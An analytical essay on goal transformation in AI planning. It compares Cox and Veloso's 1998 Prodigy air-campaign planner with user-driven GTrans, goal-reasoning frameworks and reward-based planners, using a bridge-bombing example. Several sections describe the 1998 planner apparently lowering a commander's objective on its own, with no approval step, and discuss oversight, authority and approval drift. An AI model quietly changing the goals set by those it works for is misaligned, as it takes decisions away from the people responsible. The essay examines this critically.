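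If this planner works only from its current goals, it may weaken the west river's goal as well. It then blocks one river and restricts two, for a score of 2, with a unit left over. It can use the spare unit to specialize the east river's goal back to "impassable", which returns the score to 2.5. A planner that returned to the commander's three original goals would get the same result directly, by weakening the west river's goal instead of the east river's.

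The options narrow once aircraft have flown. Suppose the report arrives after three units have brought down two west bridges and one east bridge. Two units remain for the four standing bridges, and every way of using them gives a final score of 2. The planner has lost half a point because it can't undo the strikes already made. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso that takes past actions into account when choosing a new goal. The choice depends on how far the new goal is from the original, whether it is consistent with the actions already carried out, and the cost of the plan to achieve it.

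### The 1998 experiment and a later version

Cox and Veloso tested their extended version of Prodigy on air campaign planning. They write in their abstract that the results demonstrate the approach is effective, but give no figures there. The best guide to the pattern they found is an experiment Cox ran 18 years later, with a different planner, to show the same trend in another domain.

In the later experiment, a simulated agent had to build towers of blocks. The original goal was always a sturdy tower, with mortar in every joint. If there was too little mortar, the agent could generalize the goal from "A is stably on B" to "A is on B", which required no mortar. Each block in a tower and each mortared joint earned one point. The measure of success was the agent's score as a percentage of what it would have earned with every tower fully mortared.

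The experiment compared an agent that could change its goals with the same agent using fixed goals, in 260 runs that varied the amount of mortar and the number of goals. The two versions performed equally well when there was enough mortar. When mortar was scarce, the version that could change its goals scored higher, and the fixed-goal version's score fell to zero in part of the range. The gap also widened as the number of goals increased and the amount of mortar stayed the same.

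If the 1998 results followed this trend, changing goals made no difference when Prodigy had enough aircraft and helped when it had too few. How much it helped is harder to say, since that depends on the scoring and on how severe the shortages were. An average over many runs would also depend on how many of them the experimenters set up with too few aircraft.

The later experiment is good evidence that a planner can respond to a shortage by changing its goal and then solve the new problem. The size of the advantage is less informative, because much of it follows from the scoring. A tower of *n* blocks earns *n* points without mortar and 2*n* − 1 with mortar in every joint, so the plain version is always worth more than half as much. An agent that completed all its towers would therefore score above 50% even with no mortar. The baseline never tried to build an unmortared tower, so it could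 earn no points for one.

### Weakening a goal or just avoiding failure

In the river campaign with five units, changing the goals raises the score from 0 to 2.5. Dropping the east river goal adds 2 points, and weakening it instead of dropping it adds another 0.5, or 20% of the gain. Even if restricting a river scored as much as blocking one, weakening the goal would add only a third of the total.

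The balance changes with the number of units. The table gives the best score each of four planners can reach when a restricted river is worth 0.5.

| Air units | Fixed goals | Can drop goals | Can weaken goals | Can do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Over the five rows with a shortage, the planner that can only drop goals earns 6 points, as does the one that can only weaken them. The planner that can do both earns 7.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from having at least one way to avoid complete failure, and having the second adds only 1.5 points. Weakening is more useful than dropping in mild shortages, but it fails with fewer than three units because every river still needs at least one strike.

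In the later experiment, the same calculation works for a tower with four blocks, three joints and one piece of mortar. Under the scoring rule, the agent earns nothing if its goals are fixed. If it weakens the goals for two of the joints, it can build the whole tower and earn 5 of the 7 possible points. If it dropped those two goals instead, it would still have a mortared tower of two blocks, worth 3 points if the loose blocks earn nothing. So 3 of the 5 points would come from avoiding failure, and the other 2 from weakening. The experiment did not include an agent that could only drop goals, so its results can't separate the two effects.

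Such a baseline would have been simple to build. A planner can take the goals one at a time, keep those it can achieve and skip the rest. With five units and six bridges, it would block two rivers without a taxonomy of goal changes. But the order of the goals can matter. If the west river had three bridges and there were only four units, a planner that started there would block only one river, but it could block two if it started with the central river. Planners that choose the best set from a list of optional goals avoid this problem, but *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* points out that someone has to specify the allowed goals in advance.

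If the 1998 baseline also scored zero whenever it could not achieve every goal, the results have the same limitation. They would support letting a planner settle for less than all its goals, but wouldn't show how much the more elaborate transformations add.

In the later experiment, the researchers set the value of a weakened goal by giving one point for a block and one for a mortared joint. This is reasonable when nobody depends on the tower. In an air campaign, the corresponding number represents a commander's judgment about how much a half-blocked river would help. There is no sign that Cox and Veloso obtained such judgments from commanders or their staff in 1998, and their abstract mentions no human planner.

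In 2007, Cox and Zhang tested human users, many of whom performed better with an interface that presented planning as moving and changing goals than with one that presented it as search. This supports giving people direct control over goals, but the study compared two interfaces and didn't test whether people would agree with the goals an automatic planner chose for them. To test that directly, researchers could ask officers to rank the possible outcomes of a campaign before seeing any plans, then check how often the planner's new goal led to the highest-ranked outcome that was still achievable.

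## Who decides that a goal may change

Whether officers would agree with a planner's new goal matters less if they choose or must approve it themselves. Cox and his colleagues worked on three systems that handled this choice differently. In ForMAT, Prodigy made suggestions and the user decided what to do with them. The 1998 planner selected the goal transformation itself. In GTrans, which Cox and Chen Zhang presented in 2005, the user changed the goal and Prodigy planned for the new one.

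The river campaign has only five air units to destroy six bridges, so a person or a program has to reduce the goal before Prodigy can produce a plan.

| System | Who proposes the new goal | Who can stop the change | What happens if the user is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForMAT with Prodigy | Prodigy | The user | The goal stays the same and there is no plan |
| 1998 planner | Prodigy | Apparently nobody | Prodigy plans for a weaker goal |
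| GTrans | The user | The user | The goal stays the same and there is no plan |

The ForMAT row stretches the real system a little, since the known suggestions were about forces and left the objectives alone.

### Suggestions that wait for an answer

In MI-CBP, Veloso and Mulvehill had the user specify each objective. JADE's suggestion window could have displayed a suggestion to weaken a goal, which the user could accept, reject or ignore like any other.

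Ignoring a suggestion about a force module does little harm, because the user can find a suitable module some other way. But if the user ignores a suggestion to change an impossible goal, Prodigy is left without a plan. Suppose an enemy column will reach the east river in four hours, and a strike takes three hours to prepare and fly. The user has one hour to approve the weaker goal. If the user approves it an hour late, both bridges will still be standing when the column arrives, and at 100 vehicles an hour on each bridge, 200 vehicles will cross before the strike.

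Crews can prepare three of the five strikes before the user decides which river to weaken, because the plan will include at least one strike on every river whichever one the user chooses. Effort is wasted only if the user drops a river altogether.

### Whether the 1998 planner asked for approval

The 1998 planner shows no sign of an approval step. The abstract by Cox and Veloso describes transformations implemented inside a planning system and doesn't mention a user. In related work on monitors, Veloso and colleagues left the equivalent decision to the program, and their algorithm makes any change to the plan without waiting for anyone's consent.

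Cox's later formal version works the same way. The new goal depends only on the current goal and the state of the world, so a user's consent could affect it only if someone recorded that consent as a fact in the state. This would have been easy to add, because each transformation already had a list of preconditions, and "the commander has approved weakening this goal" could have been one of them.

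A user could still have reviewed the finished plan. But such a review is a weak safeguard, because a plan for the weaker goal completely and correctly achieves that goal. An officer reading a well-organized list of five strikes would have to remember the sixth bridge to notice that anything was missing.

Cox and Veloso probably left this out because they wanted to test whether a planner could do better by changing its goals. Other researchers at the same symposium gave users a larger role. In *Towards a Framework for Continuous Planning and Execution*, Myers (1998) presented the first phase of SRI's CPEF and described users as integral to it. CPEF updated its plans in response to new requirements as well as new information, and its users could advise on repairs. It therefore had a point at which to consult someone, which Cox and Veloso's planner apparently lacked.

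### Moving goals in GTrans

Cox and Zhang's *Planning as Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (2005) gave the user direct control of the goals, and their 2007 article describes the same approach. The user works with a visual representation of the planning domain to establish goals, associate resources with particular goals, shift goals along various dimensions as conditions change, and alter the structure of earlier plans. Cox and Zhang call this "steering" goals.

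For the river campaign, the display could be a map of the rivers, bridges and air units. The work might then go as follows:

1. The user sets a goal for each river to be impassable and asks for a plan.
2. Prodigy finds none, because there are only five units.
3. The user selects the east river's goal, shifts it from "impassable" to "movement restricted", and associates the fifth unit with it.
4. The user resubmits the goals, and Prodigy returns a plan with five strikes.
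5. If a sixth unit becomes available, the user shifts the east river's goal back to "impassable" and resubmits.

The third step is a generalization and the fifth is a specialization, as in the 1998 taxonomy, but a person selects them. This also makes restoring the earlier goal more reliable, because the user remembers that it was "impassable", whereas a program that keeps only the current goal has no record of which narrower relation to restore.

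### Why GTrans hides the search

Cox and Zhang argued that the user could work with a different model of planning from the program's and need not know the details of the underlying technology. They did not object to the program planning by search, but a display based on search would show the user operators, preconditions, effects and the choices between them.

The campaign with five units shows why guiding the search could be a poor use of the user's attention, since every one of the 720 possible assignments leaves a bridge standing. The user has only six simple goal changes to consider, which are to weaken or drop the goal for any one of the three rivers. Each change gives Prodigy a problem it can solve.

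Hiding the search can also hide the reason it failed. Suppose six air units are available, but someone has mistakenly entered one at a base that is out of range. Prodigy finds no plan, and a user who sees only the goals and that result might weaken the east river's goal instead of correcting the entry. A short explanation such as "no unit in range for the sixth bridge" would be enough to prompt the user to check the data, without showing the whole search.

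A person can also lower a goal too soon. Suppose a GTrans user has to move four battalions with two planes that carry one battalion each. The user might cut the goal to two battalions before asking for a plan, forgetting that each plane could make two trips. Prodigy would return a correct plan for two, and the user might never learn that four were possible. The program could guard against this by trying the original goal anyway, or by checking whether three or four would also work before returning the plan for two.

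### The comparison with a search interface

Cox and Zhang compared presenting planning to users as search with presenting it as goal manipulation. They reported that "many users do better" with goal manipulation, but their summary gives no figures. Some users may have done equally well or better with search, though the summary doesn't identify them. These may have included people who already understood how a planner searches, because the search display would have been less of a burden to them.

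The size and cause of any advantage for GTrans would depend heavily on the problems. With six air units, nobody needs to change a goal, so a better result with GTrans would have to come from its simpler display. With five, users can succeed only if they can change the goals. If the search interface didn't let them do that, part of the difference would come from what it allowed users to do rather than from how it presented planning.

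A third interface that showed the search and also let users change the goals could separate these effects. If people did as well with it as with GTrans, control over the goals would be the important feature. If they did worse, hiding the search would have helped too.

Evaluation was difficult across the whole field. ICAPS (2005), the planning conference where Cox and Zhang presented GTrans, also held a workshop on mixed-initiative planning. Its organizers wanted to address challenges including user acceptance and the assessment of planning performance. The GTrans study was therefore useful simply because it measured users' performance.

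### Knowledge that only one side has

At the same workshop, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens (2005) argued for dividing the work according to what people and programs are good at. Automated methods can handle the huge number of combinations in an optimization problem. The user is often a professional who knows constraints that the model omits, or preferences missing from the measure of success.

In the river campaign, the planner scores weakening the east river's goal at 2.5 points and dropping it at 2. But the user may know that an allied force will need both east bridges next week. The planner's state doesn't include this, so the 1998 planner would weaken the goal and bomb one of them. If the planner only suggested the change, the user could reject it and ask to drop the goal instead. In GTrans, the user would be the one changing the goal and would not weaken it.

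This is a strong argument for involving a person, but it assumes that the person consulted has the relevant knowledge. Only an army officer who never uses the air planning system might know about next week's advance. An air planner could then approve the strike with no more relevant information than Prodigy had.

The program is much better than the user at working out what a goal requires. Few people could check by hand whether delaying one unit would let a deployment with thousands of entries fit the available transport. A suggestion can combine the two kinds of knowledge, because the program can test several new goals and show the user only those it can achieve. A GTrans user, by contrast, has to propose each goal and then find out whether a plan exists.

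### Time and workload

Changing a goal automatically is fastest, but how much the speed matters depends on the stage of planning. An air tasking order took 36 hours to produce in the 1990s, so taking ten minutes to ask a commander would rarely have mattered while the staff were preparing one. The same delay could easily matter if a new bridge appeared once aircraft were in the air.

The number of questions is a more serious problem. If each of the 10,000 force requirements in a small deployment plan is a goal, and a shortage affects 1% of them, the user would get 100 requests for approval. At two minutes each, answering them would take three hours and 20 minutes, and by then some of the answers might be out of date. GTrans would be even more work, because the user would have to decide how to change each goal without a proposal to start from. The 1998 arrangement would take none of the user's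 time during planning, but anyone who wanted to know what had changed would have to look for 100 differences afterwards.

A program could send the user only the important goal changes for approval. Veloso and colleagues compared how they filtered new information about the world to IRMA, an agent design that Bratman, Israel and Pollack published in 1988. IRMA uses an agent's existing plans as a filter, so the agent doesn't have to deliberate about every new option. A filter for goal changes might let the program delay a laundry unit by a day without asking, but require approval before removing a base's air defenses.

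Someone has to write that filter, and they cannot safely judge a change by its size, because losing one battalion may be harmless or may leave a base indefensible.

### Whose objective it is

The person using the program may have no authority over the objective. In an air campaign, guidance passes through several commanders before it reaches the staff, so an officer who changes a goal in GTrans may be lowering an objective set by someone two levels higher. The officer might have discretion to damage a bridge instead of destroying it, but probably not to let tanks cross the river.

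*Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* (1994), which describes another planner from the initiative, treats a plan as a set of constraints on how it may develop. Users and the system can jointly add or relax these constraints, and the design identifies different roles for users. If one constraint is that the east river is impassable, relaxing it amounts to a goal transformation. A system built this way could let anyone relax a constraint on which aircraft to use, but let only the commander who set the river constraint relax it.

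The commander could also give permission in advance. For example, the planner might be allowed to weaken the goal for one river but have to ask before weakening a second or dropping any. It could then proceed with five units, but with four it would have to ask the commander whether to block two rivers completely or to block one and restrict the other two. The better choice depends on how much a restricted river is worth, which the planner can't judge by itself.

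When a commander gives permission in advance, responsibility is fairly clear because the commander chose the limits. Responsibility is much less clear when a program changes the goal without such limits. If the enemy crosses the east river, the decision to leave a bridge standing might trace back to the officer who issued the plan, or to a programmer who placed "movement restricted" directly above "impassable" in a hierarchy. The programmer was describing how the two terms are related, and may never have considered whether a commander would accept one in place of the other.

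### Approval without understanding

Requiring approval makes a person responsible for a goal change but doesn't ensure that the person understands it. Suppose Prodigy prompts the user to weaken the east river's goal to "movement restricted" and reports that it has a plan to achieve every goal. The message is accurate, and the user accepts because it seems to offer a solution. But "every goal" refers to the goals after the change, and the user may have thought "restricted" meant that only a few vehicles could cross.

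A better request would describe the consequences. With one bridge standing, all 600 enemy vehicles could still cross, but three hours later than if nobody had attacked. The commander might accept that or prefer to keep the fifth unit in reserve, depending on how long the defenders need to get ready. The request should therefore include the alternatives. Offering only a choice between one new goal and no plan at all puts a lot of pressure on the user to say yes.

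Goals can drift even when users approve every change. For example, one officer might approve a reduction from four battalions to three, and an officer on the next shift might approve a reduction from three to two. Each request correctly describes the loss of one battalion, but neither officer has agreed to halve the force. Every request therefore needs to show the original goal, preferably with the reason for it, as well as the current one. Frequent requests make drift more likely, because a user who has accepted 40 harmless changes in a morning may well accept the next one without reading it.

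In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, published in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as the GTrans article, Horvitz (2007) says that people working together on a shared task have to converge on a common understanding of the situation, the goals, and the nature and timing of each other's contributions. The 1998 arrangement doesn't meet this condition if the program changes a goal without reporting it. A careless approval also fails to meet it, and that mistake may be harder to find because the record shows that both sides agreed.

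GTrans makes this misunderstanding less likely because users have to change the goal themselves, but they can still misjudge what the change will do. If a user changes a goal to "movement restricted", Prodigy will plan according to the formal definition of that phrase, which may differ from what the user meant.

### A robot that asks about unstated goals

Researchers are still working on when a program should ask. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues study goals that users never state because they think them unavoidable. A tourist who asks for a route to an art museum may expect to pass through the city center and want to see it, but a robot whose model of the city includes the metro could take the tourist underneath. To find possible unstated subgoals, the robot considers various models of the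 city that the user might have in mind and identifies the places that every route to the goal would pass through in each model. If the robot can't reach one of these places, it asks whether the user needs it. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about the unreachable places first minimizes the expected number of questions. If the user needs one, no route will work and the robot can stop asking. If not, the robot can drop it, which is much like an approved retraction. In most of their simulated environments with 64 states, this took an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 when the robot asked about every candidate. In a study with 54 participants, 68.5% preferred a robot that asked one targeted question to one that asked about everything. The method assumes that users answer truthfully and correctly, but participants' answers matched the best course of action only 68.1% of the time,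 and almost everyone answered a question about loading coffee beans incorrectly.

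## What later goal-reasoning research kept, and whether it was needed

In the Prodigy work, a single planner changed its goals. *A Distributed Planning Approach Using Multiagent Goal Transformations* (Cox, Elahi and Cleereman, 2003) extended the idea to several planners that had to cooperate, each with a different domain and different capabilities. A planner that lacked a resource or an ability altered its goal. The planners divided the tasks and joined their partial plans without a central coordinating program. The examples came from transport logistics, and Cox and his coauthors called the research preliminary.

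In an invented example, a missile battery has to travel from an inland depot to an airfield overseas. The trucking planner receives the goal "the battery is at the overseas airfield", which no truck can achieve. It changes its goal to "the battery is at the home airport" and leaves the flight to the air planner. Together, the two plans get the battery to the overseas airfield.

The trucking planner achieves less than the original goal, but the user loses nothing, whereas weakening a goal in the river campaign left a bridge standing. So although the 2003 work extended goal transformations to cases where a planner lacks an ability, it has little bearing on when a planner should lower a commander's goal. A single planner with operators for both trucks and planes would have produced "the battery is at the home airport" as an ordinary subgoal. Changing the goal is useful here because neither planner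 has all the operators.

*Achieving dynamic, multi-commander, multi-mission planning and execution* (2006) describes a military system, MADGS, that also distributed goals among agents and included a human user in the planning.

### The formal definition of 2016 and 2017

Cox and several colleagues later put goal transformations, with their preconditions and results, into mathematical form. A function β takes the current state *s* and the current goal *g*, applies whichever transformations it selects, and returns a goal *g′*:

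β(*s*, *g*) = *g′*

The function can also start with no goal, in which case β(*s*, ∅) is a goal the agent forms from the situation alone.

In the mortar experiment, the agent, MIDCA, recorded its own reasoning. When the planner failed for lack of mortar, a second layer of the program detected that the record was missing an expected plan. That layer then adopted its own goal, to make the tower goal achievable, and a plan with a single action, to transform the tower goal.

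Later research mainly made the 1998 work more general. MIDCA used SHOP instead of Prodigy, so goal transformation does not depend on one kind of planner. The 2017 version also treats changing a goal as one of six operations, along with forming a goal, selecting one to pursue, monitoring whether it is still useful, delegating it to another agent and achieving it.

### How surveys describe the early work

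By then, goal reasoning had become its own research field, the study of agents that formulate, choose, change and drop their goals. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013) collects the papers from one of the field's workshops, including a survey by Vattam, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha.

The survey credits Cox and Veloso with 13 transformations, three more than Cox listed in 2016. In its air combat example, a planner that lacks the resources to destroy a bridge can generate a new goal to damage it. Vattam and colleagues call this graceful degradation, meaning that performance declines gradually instead of collapsing.

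The survey lists goal transformation as one of seven ways to manage goals. Simpler methods include replacing the old goal whenever a new one arises, and keeping a stack in which the agent finishes the newest goal first. The survey also describes Goal Morph, a 2005 system by Vukovic and Robinson for combining web services. Goal Morph used context to narrow the possible transformations, then applied the one that led to the goals with the highest utility, a measure of value that the 1998 taxonomy lacked.

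Aha (2018), in an overview also titled *Goal Reasoning*, restates Cox's formal model but gives more space to two others. In goal-driven autonomy, an agent compares what it observes with what it expected, tries to explain any difference, forms a new goal in response and decides which goal to pursue. In the Goal Lifecycle, a goal moves from formulation through selection, planning and execution. If something goes wrong during execution, the agent can repair the plan, defer the goal or drop it.

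Neither model requires a hierarchy of broader and narrower relations. Agents that use goal-driven autonomy usually add and drop whole goals, which corresponds to insertion and retraction in the 1998 taxonomy. They seldom weaken a goal by generalization or erosion. Later researchers therefore kept the idea that an agent may change its goals, but made much less use of Cox and Veloso's detailed set of changes. In 2026, however, *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* still discussed a method for choosing a substitute for an existing goal.

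The human's role changed too. Aha considers goal reasoning relevant when an operator is not always available, and one application is an unmanned underwater vehicle that may be out of contact for weeks. Such a vehicle can't wait for approval the way a planning program at a headquarters usually can.

### Planning with rewards instead of changing goals

The strongest objection is that a good enough planner doesn't need a separate way to change goals. In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, Paredes and Ruml (2017) responded to experiments by Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, who compared an agent that used goal-driven autonomy with agents that planned only once or replanned for the original goal. The agent that could change its goals performed best, and Klenk and his coauthors took this as support for making goal reasoning a separate function.

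Paredes and Ruml built a small game with the same difficulties. A harvester searches a grid for food and takes it back to a base. Some of the food or obstacles may be hidden, an unseen enemy may attack, and a defender can escort the harvester. Each delivery earns 50 points, each move costs 1, and being in the same cell as the enemy costs 10. The planner has no list of goals to manage and simply tries to maximize its score. It uses a method called hindsight optimization:

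1. Fill in the unknown facts at random to produce several complete worlds that fit the observations so far.
2. For each action available now, find the best plan that could follow it in each of those worlds.
3. Average the scores and take the action with the best average.
4. Observe what happens, update the known facts and start again.

In one test, the harvester set out for food at position 7, found some at position 4 and took that back to the base instead. In another, it discovered that obstacles cut off one source of food and went to the other. Once no plan could reach the blocked food, its 50 points no longer affected the choice of action. Paredes and Ruml's planner did not perform any operation on a goal, though a goal reasoner might describe the second case as a retraction.

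In the escort tests, the harvester took the defender along before the enemy appeared, because the enemy was nearby in some of the sampled worlds. An agent that forms a new goal only after a surprise would have acted too late.

These were small demonstrations. Paredes and Ruml ran one instance of the food-gathering problem, one with hidden obstacles, and ten with an enemy, and did not run a goal-reasoning agent for comparison. They also say that a single planner would not perform well on problems as large as those that emergency responders or battalion commanders face.

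### A Navy ship that begins to patrol

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, ran a larger test, in which a Navy ship had to protect four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. The planner tried to minimize the total penalty points. Each move by the Navy ship added 1 point. A hit on a cargo ship added 20 and its loss added 80, while a hit on the Navy ship added 10 and its loss added 40.

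McKenney and Ruml tested each strategy three times on 200 random worlds. Hindsight optimization had a lower average cost than staying still, moving at random, following a fixed patrol route, or patrolling and then moving to protect ships that came under attack. It also did better than a version that never updated its information about the submarines. Only a planner that could see all the submarines did better.

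The ship began to patrol even though no one had given it a goal or rule to do so. To see how this can happen, suppose, using invented numbers, that in 4 of 30 sampled worlds a submarine will hit a cargo ship unless the Navy ship moves two squares. If the penalty is 20 for a hit and 2 for moving, staying still has an average penalty of about 2.7 (4 × 20 ÷ 30), so the ship moves. If only two of the samples had a submarine, the average penalty for staying still would be about 1.3, and the ship would stay where it was.

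McKenney and Ruml also report a case of "implicit" goal switching. The ship at first stayed still because its information indicated there were no submarines. When two cargo ships came under attack at once, it had to revise that information and act differently. Its instruction to minimize cost did not change.

They also criticize the earlier evidence for goal reasoning, which came partly from showing that an agent performed worse without its goal-reasoning component. Removing an engine's carburetor will stop the engine, they point out, but this doesn't prove that every engine needs one, since fuel injection might work better. The criticism also applies to Cox's mortar experiment.

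However, McKenney and Ruml's own experiment has a similar gap. None of their comparison strategies is a goal-reasoning agent, though two resemble the simple baselines from the earlier work. They claim their method works "just as well" as goal-driven autonomy, but they showed only that it can produce sensible changes of behavior and beat several simple strategies.

### Optional goals in the river campaign

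Oversubscription planning is an even simpler way to handle a shortage of aircraft. It gives each goal a value and each action a cost, then looks for the plan with the best balance between them. The planner can leave out any goal that it can't achieve or that isn't worth the cost.

In the river campaign, each river could have two optional goals, "movement restricted" and "impassable". An impassable river satisfies both, so if restricting a river is worth 0.5, making it impassable should add another 0.5. With five air units, the planner would make two rivers impassable and restrict the third. The result is the same as weakening the east river's goal, but the planner doesn't have to fail first or change a goal.

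The table compares this method with a planner that weakens one river's goal at a time until it finds a plan. It leaves out the cost of using aircraft.

| Air units | Value of a restricted river | Best plan with optional goals | Plan from weakening goals one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Two blocked, one restricted | Two blocked, one restricted |
| 4 | 0.75 | One blocked, two restricted | One blocked, two restricted |
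| 4 | 0.25 | Two blocked | One blocked, two restricted |
| 2 | 0.25 | One blocked | None |

A goal-changing planner and an oversubscription planner, which treats goals as optional, produce the same plan when the optional goals include the weaker goals and the smallest workable change also has the highest value. When the plans differ, the oversubscription planner's plan is better by the commander's values. The goal-changing planner could match it by comparing the values of all possible changes, but it would then work much like an oversubscription planner.

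If the list contained only the three "impassable" goals, the planner could drop the east river but not restrict it. The main practical question is therefore whether someone can list the acceptable weaker goals before planning starts. This seems quite feasible for a shortage of aircraft.

Vattam and colleagues acknowledge that oversubscription planning is a rational way to choose goals, but consider it insufficient when the set of goals depends on what the agent observes as it acts. For example, reconnaissance might find an unlisted fourth river on the enemy's route. But a rule could add two optional goals for every river found. The survey also describes a 2008 extension by Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati, in which the planner selects its goals again when the situation changes, with rewards for new goals and penalties for abandoning existing commitments. New observations during execution therefore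 don't by themselves require a separate theory of goal change.

### Where the values come from

A better reply is that someone has to supply the values. In McKenney and Ruml's experiment, the penalty for losing a cargo ship is 80 points, twice the penalty for losing the Navy ship. They explain that if one of the two is certain to be lost in the last step, the Navy ship should be sacrificed. A naval officer might object, perhaps because the Navy ship has a larger crew. Reducing the cargo ship's penalty to 30 points would reverse the decision, so a small table of penalties can settle a question that a commander would expect to decide.

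The costs also have to cover everything that matters. McKenney and Ruml suggest that a future version could let the ship rescue people from sinking cargo ships. Adding a rescue action would not be enough, because the planner would avoid the extra moves unless leaving people in the water also had a cost.

Aha says goal reasoning is unnecessary if an agent starts with a function that gives the right goal for every situation it could meet, but he is interested in environments where writing such a function is infeasible. Paredes and Ruml's approach partly avoids the need for one, because a planner with a few costs can produce sensible behavior in situations that nobody listed. It still depends on a model that includes the relevant possibilities. Their model specified how the enemy would move, for example, and McKenney and Ruml's limited how many submarines there could be.

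Goal transformations also need human knowledge, in the form of a hierarchy. But a single entry placing "movement restricted" above "impassable" can apply to every river, while the value of restricting movement across a river may vary from one river to the next. Vattam and colleagues thought it promising to combine goal transformations with a measure of utility, as Goal Morph had already done. This seems right to us, since the hierarchy can supply weaker goals that nobody listed, and the utility measure can then rank them.

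### Whether a person can inspect the change

A named change of goal may also be easier for people to check. A program could show the commander the message "East river changed from impassable to restricted because there are five air units for six bridges." The commander could then disagree with that decision without knowing how the planner searches.

McKenney and Ruml's ship can't send an equivalent message because its only goal, to minimize cost, never changes. To learn why it had stopped protecting a particular cargo ship, a user would have to examine the sampled worlds and their average costs. Developers could add a program to summarize these, but it would have to work out which change in the averages amounted to a change of purpose.

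This argument is much weaker against oversubscription planning, because a planner with optional goals can easily list the ones it left out. A line such as "East river: restricted, not impassable" gives the commander nearly as much information as a record of a goal transformation. The GTrans study offers only indirect support for named changes, because its users made the changes themselves.

### Adding goal change to classical planning

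Paredes and Ruml's planner was designed for uncertainty, as were most goal-reasoning agents. In *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022) asked what remains of goal reasoning when the world is fully observable and predictable. They wanted to add goal change to classical planning with as few other changes as possible.

Their example is an adventure game. The player's actions have known effects, and nothing else changes unexpectedly. But the player may meet a character who asks for an item, which creates a new goal. A classical planner can plan how to fetch the item once it has that goal, but it has no systematic way to adopt the goal.

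In classical planning, an action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*, written γ(*s*, *a*) = *s′*. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues define a similar step for goals:

β(*g*, *r*, *s*) = *g′*

Here *r* is a "refinement". Like a planning action, it has a precondition and lists of what to add and delete. To replace *g* with *g′*, it adds *g′* and deletes *g*. In the game, the precondition might be that the player and the other character are in the same place, and the refinement would add the goal "the character has the item". The planner can then use its ordinary actions to pick up the item and hand it over.

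The model drops the assumption that goals stay fixed, which the standard list of classical assumptions had left unstated. It also lets the agent plan while acting. Earlier definitions of goal-driven autonomy had dropped several other assumptions, such as predictable actions and full knowledge of the world. An agent would monitor a set of conditions that it must maintain, and if one failed, it would check whether its goals had to change.

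This usefully separates changing goals from dealing with uncertainty, but it doesn't refute Paredes and Ruml. The game's designer could give a planner points for completing any character's request. Meeting the character would then add a request to the state, and the planner would fetch the item to earn the points. Either way, the designer has to anticipate such requests. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues also provide no algorithm for choosing between refinements and no experiment, so their model describes goal changes without showing how to make good ones.

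### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about whether to call the same event a change of plan or a change of goal. Paredes and Ruml suggest that large problems may need several planners, with the actions of a high-level planner serving as goals for a lower one. If a high-level planner trying to stop tanks switches from destroying two bridges to damaging them, it has changed its plan, but the planner below it has received a new goal. Paredes and Ruml don't deny that their game involves goal reasoning, but they do deny that this reasoning needs a separate component.

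The more substantial disagreement is about what information a program can have before it starts. Paredes and Ruml's method requires a measure of success that covers everything important and stays fixed. Cox and Veloso's planner was given only a goal, with no deeper measure of success, and that goal might turn out to be impossible or no longer useful. Wellman and Doyle's account of goals in terms of preferences offers a way to connect the two approaches, because it provides a criterion for checking strategies that use goals. A designer could use that criterion to test whether a rule for weakening goals usually leads to the outcome a commander would prefer.

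If the same shortage occurs every day, it is probably worth asking commanders for values in advance and using a planner with optional goals. For a rare problem, commanders may find it easier to judge two or three specific changes than to put a number on every possible outcome. An experiment could compare the approaches by giving their designers the same information and time, then testing both programs on events neither designer had foreseen. Neither Ruml's two experiments nor Cox's mortar experiment made that comparison.
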